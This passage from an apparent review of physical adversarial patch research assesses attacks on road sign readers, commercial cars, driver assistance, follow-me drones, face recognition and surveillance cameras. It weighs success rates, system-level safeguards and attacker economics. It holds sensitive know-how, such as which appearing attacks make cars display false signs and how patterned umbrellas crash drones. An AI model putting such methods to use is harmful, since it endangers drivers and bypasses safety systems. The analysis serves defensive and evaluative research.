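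Du and colleagues see their results as evidence of a threat to satellite imagery, but that seems premature. At 30 centimetres per pixel, their roof patch would cover about 4 by 3 pixels, which leaves almost no room for a pattern. Their attacker also had the detector's weights and had already photographed the site from the right height.

It's unclear whether simulating bad weather during the optimisation helps, because the two measures in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* give opposite results. Roof patches trained with simulated snow, rain and fog cut objectness scores by 54%, compared with 73% for patches trained without them, and the paper concludes that the simulation doesn't help. But in the same table, the detector's average precision fell further with the weather-trained patches in all six comparisons. A random, unoptimised patch on the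 roof also cut average precision from 56% to 20%, so much of the drop came from simply covering the car.

### Road signs under realistic lighting

Road signs are closer to the camera than cars seen from a drone, but they appear at many sizes and in varied light. *REAP* covers this variety with 14,651 signs in 8,433 street photographs. It checked the realism of its digitally drawn patches against 44 pairs of photographs of real signs, one with a printed patch and one without.

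The attacker in these tests has the detector's weights and five pictures of each type of sign, and designs a single patch to use on all signs of that type. The table shows the share of signs that three ordinary detectors missed or misread.

| Patch on the sign | Faster R-CNN | YOLOF | DINO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 18.5% | 14.1% |
| 10 by 10 inches (25 cm square) | 15.4% | 33.7% | 32.0% |
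| 10 by 20 inches | 22.4% | 42.7% | 35.4% |
| Two of 10 by 20 inches | 50.0% | 72.8% | 62.8% |

A 25-centimetre sticker therefore makes the detector fail on only another 11% to 18% of signs. The usual synthetic test, which puts a patch on a clean drawing of a sign and pastes the drawing into a photograph, makes the same sticker look much more dangerous. On a simpler version of the benchmark with 11 types of sign, the small patch succeeded 57% to 89% of the time on drawn signs and 28% to 39% on real ones. Much of the difference came from lighting. Leaving out the lighting adjustment raised the success rate by 23 percentage points against YOLOF and 14 against Faster R-CNN.

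However, the researchers' view that the threat is smaller than people believed depends heavily on patch size. On the simpler benchmark, the pair of large patches still succeeded 82% to 86% of the time under realistic conditions, compared with 96% to 100% on drawn signs. These patches are about as large as the stickers in the best-known stop sign experiments. The results support the narrower conclusion that an attacker needs to cover a good part of the sign.

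*REAP* also tested adversarial training, which means training the detector on pictures that contain patches. Afterwards, Faster R-CNN missed 3.8% of signs with the small patch and 3.1% with none. The defence was weaker against the pair of large patches, and YOLOF still missed 57.7% of signs carrying them. The researchers found the defence's success surprising enough to call for more work before anyone relies on it. An attacker can also do better by designing a patch for one particular sign instead of a whole type. Against the adversarially trained Faster R-CNN, on the simpler benchmark, using a separate small patch for each sign raised the attack's success rate from 5% to 16%.

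### One indoor scene, one change at a time

*REAP* draws its patches digitally, so any error in its model of light affects its results. Experiments at Graz University of Technology, published in *Breaking the Illusion*, suggest that such errors can be large. The researchers set up a bottle, a cup, a tennis racket and a few other objects in a room and changed one condition at a time. They printed two kinds of patch on ordinary paper. One targeted YOLOv3 and could be placed anywhere in the camera's view, while the other targeted YOLOv5 and had to overlap the object it was meant to hide.

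The patch that could be placed anywhere still worked when rotated up to about 40 degrees around two axes, but only up to 20 degrees around the third. Dimming the room hardly affected it, while brightening it until the picture clipped removed the patch's effect entirely. A digital version kept working at every simulated brightness.

Coloured light caused the biggest disagreement between simulation and reality. Under one setting of a coloured lamp, YOLOv3 scored a mean average precision of 0.40 with the real patch in view. When the researchers recoloured an ordinary picture of the scene to match, the detector scored only 0.14, a discrepancy they put at about 64%. The simulation therefore made the patch look much more harmful than it was. Part of the gap arose because the network that chose the matching colours had learned from 23 images and matched the photographs poorly. The result is still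 a useful warning, because many designers use random colour shifts of this kind to prepare a patch for changing light.

Small changes of angle also weakened the patches placed on objects. YOLOv5 detected the tennis racket with a confidence of 0.92 without a patch and 0.13 with one facing the camera. Tilting the patch by 30 degrees raised the confidence to 0.60 in one direction and 0.77 in the other. The study used one scene and two old detectors, so its exact limits won't carry over to other systems.

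### Patterns that survive shrinking

If distance destroys fine detail, a designer can try to build the patch from larger blocks of colour. Bagley, Meakin and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters*, do this with an algorithm that groups neighbouring pixels of similar colour into regions and gives each region its average colour. Let $c$ be the list of pixel values for one colour channel. Let $A$ be a table with a 1 wherever a pixel (row) belongs to a region (column) and a 0 elsewhere, and let $\Gamma$ hold one over the number of pixels in each region. The simplified patch is then

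$$\hat c=A\,\Gamma A^{\top}c$$

Multiplying by $\Gamma A^{\top}$ averages each region, and multiplying by $A$ copies that average back to every pixel in the region. The gradient passes through the same matrix, so each pixel receives its region's average gradient. The algorithm redraws the regions as the colours change, so the optimisation shapes the regions as well as their colours.

In digital tests, YOLOv2's average precision fell from 100% to 16% with the better of two such patches and to 25% with an older patch that lacked the regions. A random pattern lowered it only to 92%. When the pixels were grouped after the optimisation instead of during it, precision fell only to 31%, so the patch works better when it is optimised in its coarser form.

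Bagley and colleagues displayed patches on a screen in front of six life-sized cardboard cutouts of celebrities and filmed them from 2 to 9 metres, at up to 45 degrees to either side. The new patches tended to beat the older one at most distances and angles. All the patches tended to weaken with distance, though erratically, and some kept working at extreme angles. Using a screen lets researchers compare patches in exactly the same position, but it emits its own light, and the test leaves out the effects of printing. With real people, the patches failed under most of the movements and rotations the team tried. Bagley and colleagues say their physical results on detectors other than the one they attacked were too weak to report.

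The patch was ineffective with fewer than about 1,000 regions, even in digital tests. That is roughly a 32-by-32 grid, so a camera probably needs at least 32 pixels across the patch to capture every region. A camera with a 1,280-pixel-wide picture and a 70-degree view records 32 pixels across a sheet of A4 paper, 21 centimetres wide, only within about 6 metres. Coarser patterns can extend a patch's range, but there seems to be a limit to how coarse they can be and still work.

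In other tests on people, patches also worked best at close range. *MVPatch* (2023) used 3,984 photographs taken from 1 to 4 metres, and its patch succeeded 72% of the time at 1 metre and less often further away. Two of the rival patches did best at 2 metres. The patches by Yan and colleagues, which transferred well between detectors in digital tests, worked best in physical tests at 1 to 1.5 metres. Many surveillance cameras film people from much further away.

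### Mapping where a patch works

These studies each photographed a patch from a limited set of positions. *AdvScene*, by Xiaoyong Yuan and Lan Zhang of Clemson University, measures the "operational envelope", the set of viewpoints and distances from which one fixed patch succeeds.

The method starts with photographs of a real scene from many sides. Software turns them into a three-dimensional model made of a huge number of small, coloured, semi-transparent blobs, which a computer can render from any viewpoint. The researchers optimise a patch on a single photograph, then build it into the three-dimensional model by recolouring some of the blobs on the object's surface and adding new ones for the fine pattern. Only that photograph shows how the patch should look, so they add penalties to keep the new blobs on the surface and the rest of the scene unchanged from other angles. They can then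 render the patched scene from thousands of positions and run the vision model on each picture.

To check the renderings, the researchers printed the patches and photographed them on seven objects, including three road signs, a laptop and a book, with about 305 pictures per scene. The attack counted as successful only if the target model, a vision transformer, gave the label the attacker had chosen. The last column shows the usual shortcut of warping a flat patch and pasting it onto the picture.

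| Distance | Viewing angle | Printed patch | *AdvScene* | Flat paste |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | Under 15° | 62.6% | 58.6% | 50.0% |
| Under 1 m | 15–45° | 30.2% | 31.7% | 57.7% |
| Under 1 m | Over 45° | 0.2% | 0.0% | 59.9% |
| 1–3 m | Under 15° | 60.7% | 63.7% | 44.5% |
| 1–3 m | 15–45° | 49.0% | 53.4% | 47.2% |
| 1–3 m | Over 45° | 66.9% | 61.6% | 55.6% |
| Over 3 m | Under 15° | 24.7% | 42.2% | 13.9% |
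| Over 3 m | 15–45° | 20.2% | 34.8% | 8.3% |
| All | All | 45.3% | 46.0% | 51.7% |

For close, slanted views, the flat paste predicts 60% success, but the printed patch almost never works. *AdvScene* gets those views right. Its headline figure of 99.3% agreement compares only the two overall averages, so errors in opposite directions cancel out. Beyond 3 metres, *AdvScene* overestimates success by about 15 to 17 percentage points. The printed patches did best at 1 to 3 metres and more than 45 degrees, which is surprising given how rarely they worked on slanted views closer in. Each row of the table may cover a different mix of objects, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of angle.

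Yuan and Zhang then rendered 2,457 views of each of 59 scenes with everyday objects and 28 driving scenes with road signs. For attacks that only have to cause an error, they subtracted the errors the model made without a patch. This control is essential because models fail from awkward positions even without a patch. *A Privacy Enhancing Technique to Evade Detection by Street Video Cameras* (2025) found that distance, angle, height and light alone create blind spots where a pedestrian detector has low confidence.

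In the object scenes, targeted attacks worked best near the original viewpoint, and their success fell sharply as the camera moved away. Attacks that only had to cause an error or hide the object worked from a wider range of viewpoints. Rolling the camera made little difference, since the patch stays the same size and shape in the picture. In the driving scenes, the range of positions where attacks worked was lopsided, because a car passes a roadside sign along one path and its camera views the sign increasingly from the side. YOLOv8 and RT-DETR also failed from different positions in the same scene, so where a patch works depends on the detector as well as the pattern.

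In the same renderings, a patch optimised without random transformations worked almost nowhere except at its original viewpoint. Adding random changes of perspective, rotation and size during optimisation widened the range considerably, while random blur and noise on their own did almost nothing. The penalties for unprintable colours and fine detail made little difference to where the patch worked, but they may still help in other ways, because *AdvScene* did not vary lighting, weather or print quality. Larger patches succeeded more often but still failed at long range and at steep angles.

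### When an average is enough

An average success rate combines how often a patch works from each position with how often the test includes that position:

$$\bar s=\sum_{\theta} w(\theta)\,s(\theta)$$

A patch's overall success rate is an average of its success rates from each camera position, weighted by the share of test pictures taken from there. The experimenter sets these weights by choosing where to take the pictures. In the *AdvScene* photographs, the same set of patches would score over 60% in a test that used only frontal views within 3 metres, and below 25% in one that used only views from further away. Both figures are correct, but neither predicts how well the patches will work where the camera sees them from other positions.

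The average also doesn't show whether the patch's failures are scattered or clustered. Suppose a patch hides a person in 90% of frames and the person is in view for 30 frames. If the frames were independent, the chance of the detector missing the person in all 30 would be $0.9^{30}$, or about 4%. If all the failures came from one corner of the room and the person stayed out of it, the chance would be 100%. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* uses a better measure, the longest unbroken stretch in which the detector missed a pedestrian filmed from 20 metres away down to zero with an A4 patch on the chest.

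A patch that works only within a narrow range of distances and angles is enough for an attacker who can choose where to stand. In front of a fixed camera at an entrance, the attacker can hold the patch at the right distance, face the lens and try again if it fails. An attack that makes a system detect an object that isn't there may also need to work only briefly, if detecting a false sign in a few frames is enough to make a car brake.

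Hiding something from a moving camera is much harder because the attacker doesn't control the camera's path. As a car approaches a stop sign, its camera records the sign at every distance from far away to a few metres. A patch that works only at close range may take effect after the car has detected the sign, and many cars' software will store that detection. To hide the sign throughout the approach, the patch would have to work when it covers a few pixels as well as when it covers hundreds. These studies didn't show printed patches working over anything close to that range.

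## Whether fooling the model makes the whole system fail

A patch that hides a stop sign from a detector does not necessarily make a car run the sign, because the detector's output goes through several more stages before the car acts. Each stage can correct an error, ignore it or make it worse. Researchers have tested few complete products, but their results suggest that hiding an object from a whole system is much harder than hiding it from a detector, while making the system react to something false can be easier.

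### From a wrong box to an accident

Most products act on a sequence of frames rather than a single one. A tracker links the boxes from successive frames into a record of one object, called a track. It typically starts a track only after several detections in a row, so it ignores very brief false alarms. It also keeps the track when the detector misses the object for some frames. If a tracker receives ten frames a second and drops an object after two seconds without a detection, an attacker has to make the detector miss a tracked object in 20 consecutive frames to erase it.

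Other safeguards work differently, and none of them covers every attack.

| Safeguard | How it can stop an attack | When it doesn't help |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking | Carries an object through frames where the detector misses it | The detector never finds the object, or misses it for too long |
| Map | Lists a sign that the camera missed | The sign is new or temporary, or the car has no such map |
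| Another sensor | Radar or lidar measures the distance to an obstacle without the camera | The attack changes what a sign seems to say, which radar can't read |
| Planning rules | Reject an implausible speed limit or cap the braking force | The false reading is plausible |
| Driver or human reviewer | Overrides the car or checks the recording | The person has too little time or isn't watching |

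In their 2023 simulations, Wang and colleagues ran three published hiding attacks against four popular detectors inside a driving system that also included tracking, planning and control. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) summarizes their finding that an attack can make the detector miss its target more than 70% of the time without affecting the system as a whole.

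A disturbance that has little effect on the model can also have a serious effect on the car. *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) applied 72 kinds of non-adversarial disturbance to camera and lidar data, first on recordings and eventually on a full-scale autonomous vehicle as it drove. Some camera disturbances that had little effect in the tests on recordings made the moving vehicle unstable. Lidar disturbances degraded perception more consistently, but the degradation poorly predicted whether the vehicle would fail. A developer therefore can't tell whether a car is safe from the detector's scores alone.

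### Four commercial cars on a rooftop

Wang and colleagues ran the most direct test of hiding attacks on products, a study of commercial traffic sign recognition presented at NDSS, a security conference, in 2025. They chose four recent car models and three published attacks. Since they didn't have the cars' own recognition models, they designed each attack on two surrogate models, for six designs in total. They drove the cars on a rooftop past the altered signs at 5 mph (8 km/h), with three runs for every combination of car, sign, attack and surrogate.

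Two of the 30 combinations worked, a success rate of 6.67%, compared with 51.6% in the papers that introduced the attacks. Both hid the stop sign from the same car in every run.

Three runs give little evidence about any one combination. An attack that works 60% of the time would fail all three runs in 6% of such tests, and one that works half the time would succeed in all three in 12%. The evidence for the overall pattern is much stronger, because 28 combinations failed in all three runs, for a total of 84 failures.

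The low speed probably made the sign harder to hide. A car at 5 mph takes about 13 seconds to cover the last 30 metres before a sign, while a car at 30 mph takes a little over two. The slower car's camera records six times as many frames, each of which gives the detector another chance to find the sign. But a driver approaching a real stop sign usually slows down, so part of a normal approach resembles the test.

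### Spatial memorisation

Three of the four cars had a feature that Wang and colleagues call spatial memorisation. Once the software has detected a sign, it remembers it until the car passes the sign's position, even if the camera no longer detects the sign. This defeats a patch that works only at close range.

The same feature helps an attacker who wants a false sign to appear, because one wrong detection is enough to store it. Suppose that an approach contains $n$ moments at which the software could register a sign, and that the attack fools the detector at moment $i$ with probability $p_i$. If the moments are independent, the chances of success are

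$$P_{\text{hide}}=\prod_{i=1}^{n}p_i,\qquad P_{\text{appear}}=1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)$$

The first product is the chance that the attack works at every moment. The second is the chance that it fails at every moment, so subtracting it from 1 gives the chance that it works at least once. With ten moments, the results are:

| Success at each moment | Hiding attack | Appearing attack |
|---|---|---|
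| 99% | 90.4% | almost 100% |
| 90% | 34.9% | almost 100% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| 10% | almost 0% | 65.1% |

If a hiding attack and an appearing attack each worked in half the frames, a paper that averages over frames would give both a score of 50%. Against a car with spatial memorisation, which remembers what it has detected, the hiding attack would almost never work and the appearing attack almost always would.

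Successive frames are nearly identical, so the attack's results in them are not independent. If a hiding attack that works 90% of the time at each moment always succeeded or failed at all ten moments together, it would work on 90% of approaches, rather than the 35% calculated by assuming independence. If no approach contained more than one failure, every approach would contain exactly one, and the attack would never work. At 50% per moment, a hiding attack could work on anywhere from 0% to 50% of approaches, and an appearing attack on anywhere from 50% to 100%.

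A patch's success also changes with distance, so a single stretch of road where the detector reliably reads the sign can bring the attack's overall chance of success close to zero. *AdROD* (2026), which presents a defence for detectors, tested SysAdv, the stronger attack that Wang and colleagues designed after their 2023 simulations. A vehicle-mounted camera approached a stop sign with a SysAdv patch from 20 metres away, and the patch had no effect in the first 125 frames. If a car with spatial memorisation had read the sign in any of those frames, the patch's effect in later frames would have made no difference.

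Wang and colleagues based new success measures on this reasoning and applied them to white-box versions of the three attacks. Success fell to 6.6% or less for two of them, while the third, SIB, still reached 45.1%. Poor transfer did not cause these drops, because the attacker had the detector's weights.

### Why 28 attacks failed

Spatial memorisation doesn't explain very well why attacks failed on the real cars. The one car without the feature resisted all six designs, and the car that was fooled twice had it. Memorisation is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for an attack to fail.

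The attacks may instead have failed because the patches were designed on surrogate models and transferred poorly. This is the better explanation for the car without memorisation, since its detector could defeat the attack by finding the sign only late in the approach, though other features of that car's software could also have played a part. The patches must have transferred extremely well to the car that was fooled, because its software never registered the sign at any point in any run.

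The two remaining cars both memorise signs and resisted every attack, so either memorisation or poor transfer could explain the failures. If memorisation alone leaves SIB with 45.1% success, its complete failure on these cars suggests that it also transferred badly. The evidence is weaker for the other two attacks, because memorisation alone would nearly have defeated them. Wang and colleagues ruled out maps as an explanation, and no map would list a stop sign that researchers had put up on a rooftop.

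An experimenter could test whether the patch failed to transfer or the car relied on an earlier detection by covering the altered sign until the car is close, at the distance where the patch works best on the surrogates. If the car then reads the sign, the patch hasn't transferred. If the car misses the sign but reads it on a full approach, it must have relied on an early detection. Recording the detector's output for every frame would be a more direct test, but carmakers seldom give outsiders access to that output.

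The distinction affects how long the cars will stay safe. An attacker can fix poor transfer by finding a better surrogate, and some recent patches do transfer much better. But a better surrogate doesn't help early in the approach, when the patch covers too few pixels.

### Making a sign appear

If the calculation above is right, appearing attacks should work much better on commercial cars than hiding attacks. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested an appearing attack called DiffSign on the sign readers of two leading car brands.

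DiffSign uses an image generator that turns random noise and a written description into a picture. The description is of something like a stop sign with a ghost painted on it in place of the word. Ma and colleagues adjust the generator's starting noise until the YOLOv5 detector recognises the picture as the sign they want. A second term in the objective keeps the picture close to the description, because without it the word "STOP" tends to reappear. They print the result as a poster 60 centimetres square.

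The researchers drove each car past a poster ten times in each scenario, with the poster either straight ahead or off to the side. One poster imitated a 5 km/h speed limit sign and the other a "children crossing" sign. An experimenter in the back seat watched the car's displays. Between runs, the researchers moved the car away from the site to clear any stored signs. The cars displayed the false sign in 97% of all runs.

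The calculation would lead us to expect the contrast with 6.67%, though the two studies also used different cars, signs and design methods. DiffSign transfers unusually well. In outdoor tests on a sunny day, its stop sign poster, designed on YOLOv5, fooled six other detectors in 64% to 100% of frames. At night, YOLOv5 reported the stop sign in only 47.8% of frames, but Ma and colleagues argue that spatial memorisation could turn that into 100% success at the system level.

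A false sign on the dashboard shows that the sign reader failed, but not that the car would brake. To test braking, Ma and colleagues used a simulator in which the software acts on the sign. The simulated car stopped in all ten runs for DiffSign and in none for three earlier patterns, even though one of those had the word "STOP" on it. Ma and colleagues attribute the difference to the distance at which each pattern can be detected. In a separate outdoor comparison, a detector detected the DiffSign poster from up to 30 metres away, but a poster made with SIB only from about 15.

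This result qualifies the claim that an appearing attack needs to work for only a moment. One detection may be enough to put a sign on the display, but a car has to detect the sign in time to respond, and its planning software may require several detections in a row. If it requires three, an attack that fools the model in every second frame will never succeed, even though its average success rate per frame is 50%.

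A driver could also notice the mistake. Of 121 people who looked at pictures of the posters, 21% thought they showed a real sign of the intended type, compared with 90% for genuine signs. The attack depends on this difference between people and detectors. When Ma and colleagues removed only the wording from the description of a stop sign, 19% of people still recognised a stop sign, while the detector recognised one 82% of the time. Such a poster may keep the sign's red colour and shape, which makes the error more like the Waymo cars stopping for a T-shirt than a classifier labelling a banana as a toaster.

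Brief attacks can also cause a car to brake by making an obstacle look closer. *Illusion of Depth* (Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues, 2026) gives the measurements behind the University of Florida's announcement about repeating patterns. On the ZED2, a commercial two-camera sensor, the patterns made obstacles appear up to 20 metres further away or 12 metres closer. In a real driving setting, half a second was enough to trigger emergency braking in a popular autonomous driving framework. A car at 40 km/h, the highest speed tested in simulation, travels less than 6 metres in that time. These plain patterns aren't adversarial patches, but they show how short an attack can be when the attacker wants only a single reaction.

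### Automatic brakes and drivers

Emergency braking is a safeguard when the attack makes a car ahead look too far away. Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System*, measured how much it helps. In a driving simulator, they tested openpilot, driver assistance software that people can add to more than 300 car models. They altered its model's output by amounts that patches had produced in earlier experiments, rather than showing it patches. One attack added 10 to 38 metres to the estimated distance to the car ahead, another bent the path that the car was trying to follow, and a third did both.

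Without safeguards, every attacked run ended in an accident. The table shows the share of accidents that different safeguards prevented.

| Safeguard | Car ahead looks too far away | Bent path | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver who reacts after 2.5 seconds | 40% | 48% | 69% |
| Automatic braking that uses the fooled distance | 19% | 40% | 26% |
| Automatic braking with its own sensor | 100% | 41% | 42% |
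| Driver, limits on commands, and braking with its own sensor | 100% | 53% | 52% |

The difference between 19% and 100% follows from how the brakes decide when to act. They divide the distance to the car ahead by the closing speed to get the time to a collision, and brake when this falls below a threshold that depends on the car's own speed $v$:

$$\frac{\text{distance}}{\text{closing speed}}<\frac{v}{3.8}$$

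Here $v$ is in metres per second and the threshold is in seconds. Suppose the car is travelling at 15 metres per second and closing the gap to the obstacle at 3 metres per second. The threshold is 3.9 seconds, so the brakes should come on at a distance of about 12 metres. If the attack adds 38 metres to the apparent distance, that distance never falls below 38 metres, which is nearly 13 seconds at the closing speed, and the brakes don't come on. A separate radar would measure the true distance, but extra safeguards add much less protection if they all rely on the fooled camera.

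Safeguards can also interfere with each other. When both the distance and the path were wrong, the driver alone prevented 69% of accidents, but adding the other safeguards cut this to 52%, because automatic braking had priority over the driver and sometimes overrode the steering that would have kept the car in its lane. Reaction time also mattered. Against the bent path, a driver who reacted in one second prevented 77.5% of accidents, compared with 40% for one who took 3.5 seconds. In earlier work cited in *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, patches on the road surface pushed cars out of their lane before a typical driver could react.

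These percentages come from a simulation in which the driver follows fixed rules and every attack fools the model. They measure how well the safeguards work once the model is fooled, not how often a patch would fool it. Even without an attack, the software had 12 accidents in 120 runs, ten of them when the car ahead braked suddenly to a stop.

In some newer driving systems, called end-to-end systems, one model turns camera pictures directly into a planned path, which leaves fewer separate stages to catch an error. *Off the Rails* (2026) tested universal patches on four such planners, using recorded drives. On one recording, a patch designed to cause collisions succeeded against all four, while a random pattern caused no consistent harm. Across all the recordings, the effect varied widely, and one planner's score fell by at most 3.3%. A planned collision in a recording doesn't prove that a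 car would crash, because a moving car replans many times a second.

*Beyond Crash* (2026) deals with this by letting the attacker respond too. An attacking car drives ahead of the victim and shows patches on a rear-mounted screen to lead the victim to a place the attacker chooses. The attack worked in simulation and on a toy-scale car with a phone as the screen, but neither setup had the safeguards of a commercial vehicle.

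### Drones that follow an umbrella

The clearest success of an optimised pattern against complete products is an attack on consumer drones that follow and film a person. In *FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025), the person being followed opens an umbrella printed with such a pattern towards the drone, which then flies closer.

The attack exploits the way in which the drone controls its distance. A person of height $H$ at distance $d$ appears in the picture with a height of $fH/d$, where $f$ depends on the lens. The drone starts at a distance $d_0$ and moves so as to keep the tracker's box at its original height, $fH/d_0$. Suppose the umbrella makes the tracker lock onto a smaller area, so that the box is only a fraction $r$ of the height it should be. The drone flies forward until

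$$r\,\frac{fH}{d}=\frac{fH}{d_0},\qquad\text{so}\qquad d=r\,d_0$$

If the box shrinks to half its proper height, the drone halves its distance. Tracking and control, which usually smooth out a detector's mistakes, here turn one into movement. To bring a drone all the way in, $r$ has to keep falling as it approaches, so Xie and colleagues also designed patterns with smaller and smaller targets inside them. On trackers whose weights they had, these patterns always brought the drone within half a metre, while the simpler ones never did. (For safety, a person carried the drone in these tests, and walked forward until the box regained its original size.)

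Xie and colleagues then tested the attack on three commercial drones, ten flights each, without using the weights of their tracking models. The DJI Mini 4 Pro started 12 metres from its target. It came within 9 metres in six flights, close enough for a net gun, and within 6 metres in three, but it never crashed. The DJI Neo and the HoverAir X1, which normally follow at about 2 metres, crashed in six and eight flights respectively. The researchers suspect that these two lightweight drones lack a check on the tracker's state that the Mini 4 Pro has.

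Only one of the umbrella designs fooled the commercial drones, and it was one of the simpler patterns, which looked somewhat like a standing person. In digital tests against the tracker it was designed on, this type of pattern scored 42.0%, while a printed photograph of the person the drone was following scored 46.3%. A photograph on an umbrella might therefore have fooled the drones too. The flights show that a print can make a complete product fail, but they are weaker evidence that the print has to be adversarial.

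The attacker also had advantages that a roadside sticker lacks. The umbrella was large, close and facing the camera, and the person holding it could crouch behind it, which raised the success rate.

### Face recognition and surveillance

In face recognition, whether a wrong output is a failure depends on the product. *From Pixels to Reality* (2026) tested a patch shown on a phone that a person holds near their lower face. Its targets included a real face recognition camera and the commercial service Face++. A server takes ten minutes to an hour to make patches for a particular person. In successful attacks, the camera still detected a face but could not verify who it was.

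Using a patch on a phone screen to avoid recognition would not get an outsider through a locked door, because the door opens only for people the system recognizes. It would help someone on a list of banned people get past a camera, provided that no guard objects to the phone. The phone also covers part of the face, so a fair test needs a comparison with the same phone showing an ordinary picture. *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* (2025) reports that people wearing a printed patch evaded a recent face recognition model, but that result is for the model alone, without a guard, a second camera or a rule for handling unknown faces.

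Published research on surveillance gives more evidence about detectors than about the systems around them. In their review *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems*, Dela Cruz, Santos and Navarro (2026) argue that hiding a person in one frame may have little practical effect if the tracker recovers their identity later. Many night-time systems also combine ordinary cameras with thermal ones, which record heat and are largely unaffected by printed colours. Researchers have responded by designing patches for both kinds of camera, and clothing that the wearer can heat when needed. These are harder to make than a printed shirt, and according to the review, testing of them within whole systems is still uneven.

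A network of cameras has more chances to detect a car. TechSpot's *A cybersecurity researcher covered a Toyota in an AI-generated pattern* (2026) describes a car covered in a pattern meant to confuse Flock's cameras. Such a car may have to pass many of them on one journey. If it escaped each camera 80% of the time and the results were independent, it would escape five in a row only 33% of the time. Cameras with the same software would tend to succeed or fail together, so the true figure could be much higher.

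Attacks can also defeat surveillance without hiding anyone. Dela Cruz and colleagues point to attacks that leave a person visible but make the tracker swap that person's identity with someone else's. The error can persist after the pattern has left the picture, because the tracker attaches each new detection to the wrong record. Other attacks show the operator many people who aren't there. A test that counts only missed detections would record neither kind of attack as a success, although either could leave an operator following the wrong person.

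## Whether an attacker would choose a patch over simpler means

Even when a patch can make a whole system fail, an attacker has other ways to get the same result. Gilmer and colleagues make this point with a photograph of a stop sign that has fallen over. Knocking a sign over is much easier than designing a sticker, and it works on any car's software, at any distance or angle and in any light. An attacker could also put a bag over the sign or cover it with a picture of a different sign.

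They apply the same reasoning to other targets. At a checkpoint that admits only listed people, an intruder could wear glasses designed to fool the face recognition software, but a guard might still notice the wrong face. A high-quality prosthetic disguise could fool both the software and the guard. A driver who wants to avoid traffic cameras could use a retractable plate cover or fake mud. Someone who wants a cash machine to misread a cheque might do better with ordinary forgery, because a bank teller who compares the cheque with the transaction will notice a misread amount.

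Unlike the bag, the prosthetic probably costs more than the glasses, but an attacker would choose it because it does more. The argument is therefore that a patch is often poor value, even where the alternative isn't cheap.

### What a patch has to offer

A simple sum shows what a patch would need to beat the bag. Let $s$ be the chance that an attack succeeds, $V$ what success is worth to the attacker, $c$ the cost of preparing the attack, $q$ the chance of being caught and $L$ the loss if that happens. The attacker expects to gain $sV-c-qL$, and should prefer the patch only if

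$$(s_{\text{patch}}-s_{\text{bag}})\,V>(c_{\text{patch}}-c_{\text{bag}})+(q_{\text{patch}}-q_{\text{bag}})\,L$$

A bag over the sign hides it from every camera, so $s_{\text{bag}}$ is close to 1 and the left side can't be much above zero. The patch also costs more to prepare. An attacker has reason to choose it only if it makes them less likely to be caught or if it achieves something the bag doesn't, and in the second case $V$ is no longer the same for both.

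### What attackers of machine learning do

The best evidence about attackers' choices comes from phishing and spam. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues argue in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2023) that people who attack machine learning systems mostly use simple tactics. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI failures, and found no incident caused by an adversarial example. They then asked a security company for data from its phishing detector, which uses deep learning to spot web pages that imitate real companies to steal passwords.

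In July 2022 alone, the phishing detector gave uncertain results for about 9,000 samples, which experts had to check by hand. The great majority were unlike anything in its training data. The researchers examined 100 of the others for signs of deliberate evasion. *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (2024) lists the tactics they found, and some pages used more than one. The most common, none of which requires computing gradients, were an altered style for the company's name (25 pages), a blurry logo (23) and cropping (20). On 16 pages, the company's name was missing altogether.

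These counts are weaker evidence than they look. The researchers inferred each tactic from the finished page, and a blurry logo may only mean that a criminal copied it badly. The sample also contains only pages that the detector classified with low confidence. A well-optimised attack would aim for a wrong classification with high confidence, and a page that achieved this would never have reached the experts.

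Apruzzese and colleagues also describe Facebook's layered spam detection. The first layers block attacks on a large scale, including repeated queries meant to probe the system. Few events reach the last layer, where deep learning is most useful. The final decision draws on several layers and isn't immediate, so a spammer can't easily tell which change got a message through.

Their third case is a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-place team used 608 and submitted first. Both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. The number of queries, the usual measure of an attack's effort, is therefore a poor guide to how much time people spend on it. Of 88 papers on adversarial machine learning from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, only three gave a cost in money,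 and none counted human effort.

None of these cases involves a camera. The phishing pages come closest, since many of the tactics changed an image, but the images reached the detector as files. That arguably makes phishing a good place to look for optimised attacks, because phishers can make thousands of attempts and no printer or lens distorts their images. If blurred logos are still enough for them, a person with one sticker and one chance has even less reason to optimise. The analogy is limited, though, because a phisher can redesign the whole page, while someone attacking a street camera can change only part of the scene. Apruzzese and colleagues leave open whether real attackers compute gradients, writing that they "cannot prove it (yet)".

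### Where the simpler means falls short

Anyone driving past can see a bag over a sign, so it may not stay on for long, but a sticker that looks like graffiti or wear might stay for weeks. Suppose 20 cars an hour with the targeted software pass the sign, somebody removes the bag after an hour, and the sticker lasts 30 days. The bag affects 20 cars, while 14,400 pass the sticker, so the sticker affects as many if it works on one car in 720. This is the best argument for the patch, but it fails if the patch never works on that model of car, as happened in most of the tests by Wang and colleagues.

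Placing a patch is also more selective than removing a stop sign, which endangers everyone at the junction. A patch affects only vehicles that read signs by machine, which helps an attacker who wants to discredit one manufacturer but is a disadvantage for plain sabotage.

**Avoiding suspicion.** A mask hides a face from a camera but attracts attention. In the case of the banned visitor, Gilmer and colleagues assume that guards check that everyone's face is visible, which rules out a mask. A patterned shirt would satisfy the guards, and its owner could wear it all day. However, the shirts in most experiments hide a person from person detectors and don't stop face recognition. Patches against face recognition usually go on or near the face, where a guard will see them. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, add that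 an obvious sticker on a hat signals that the wearer is trying to hide.

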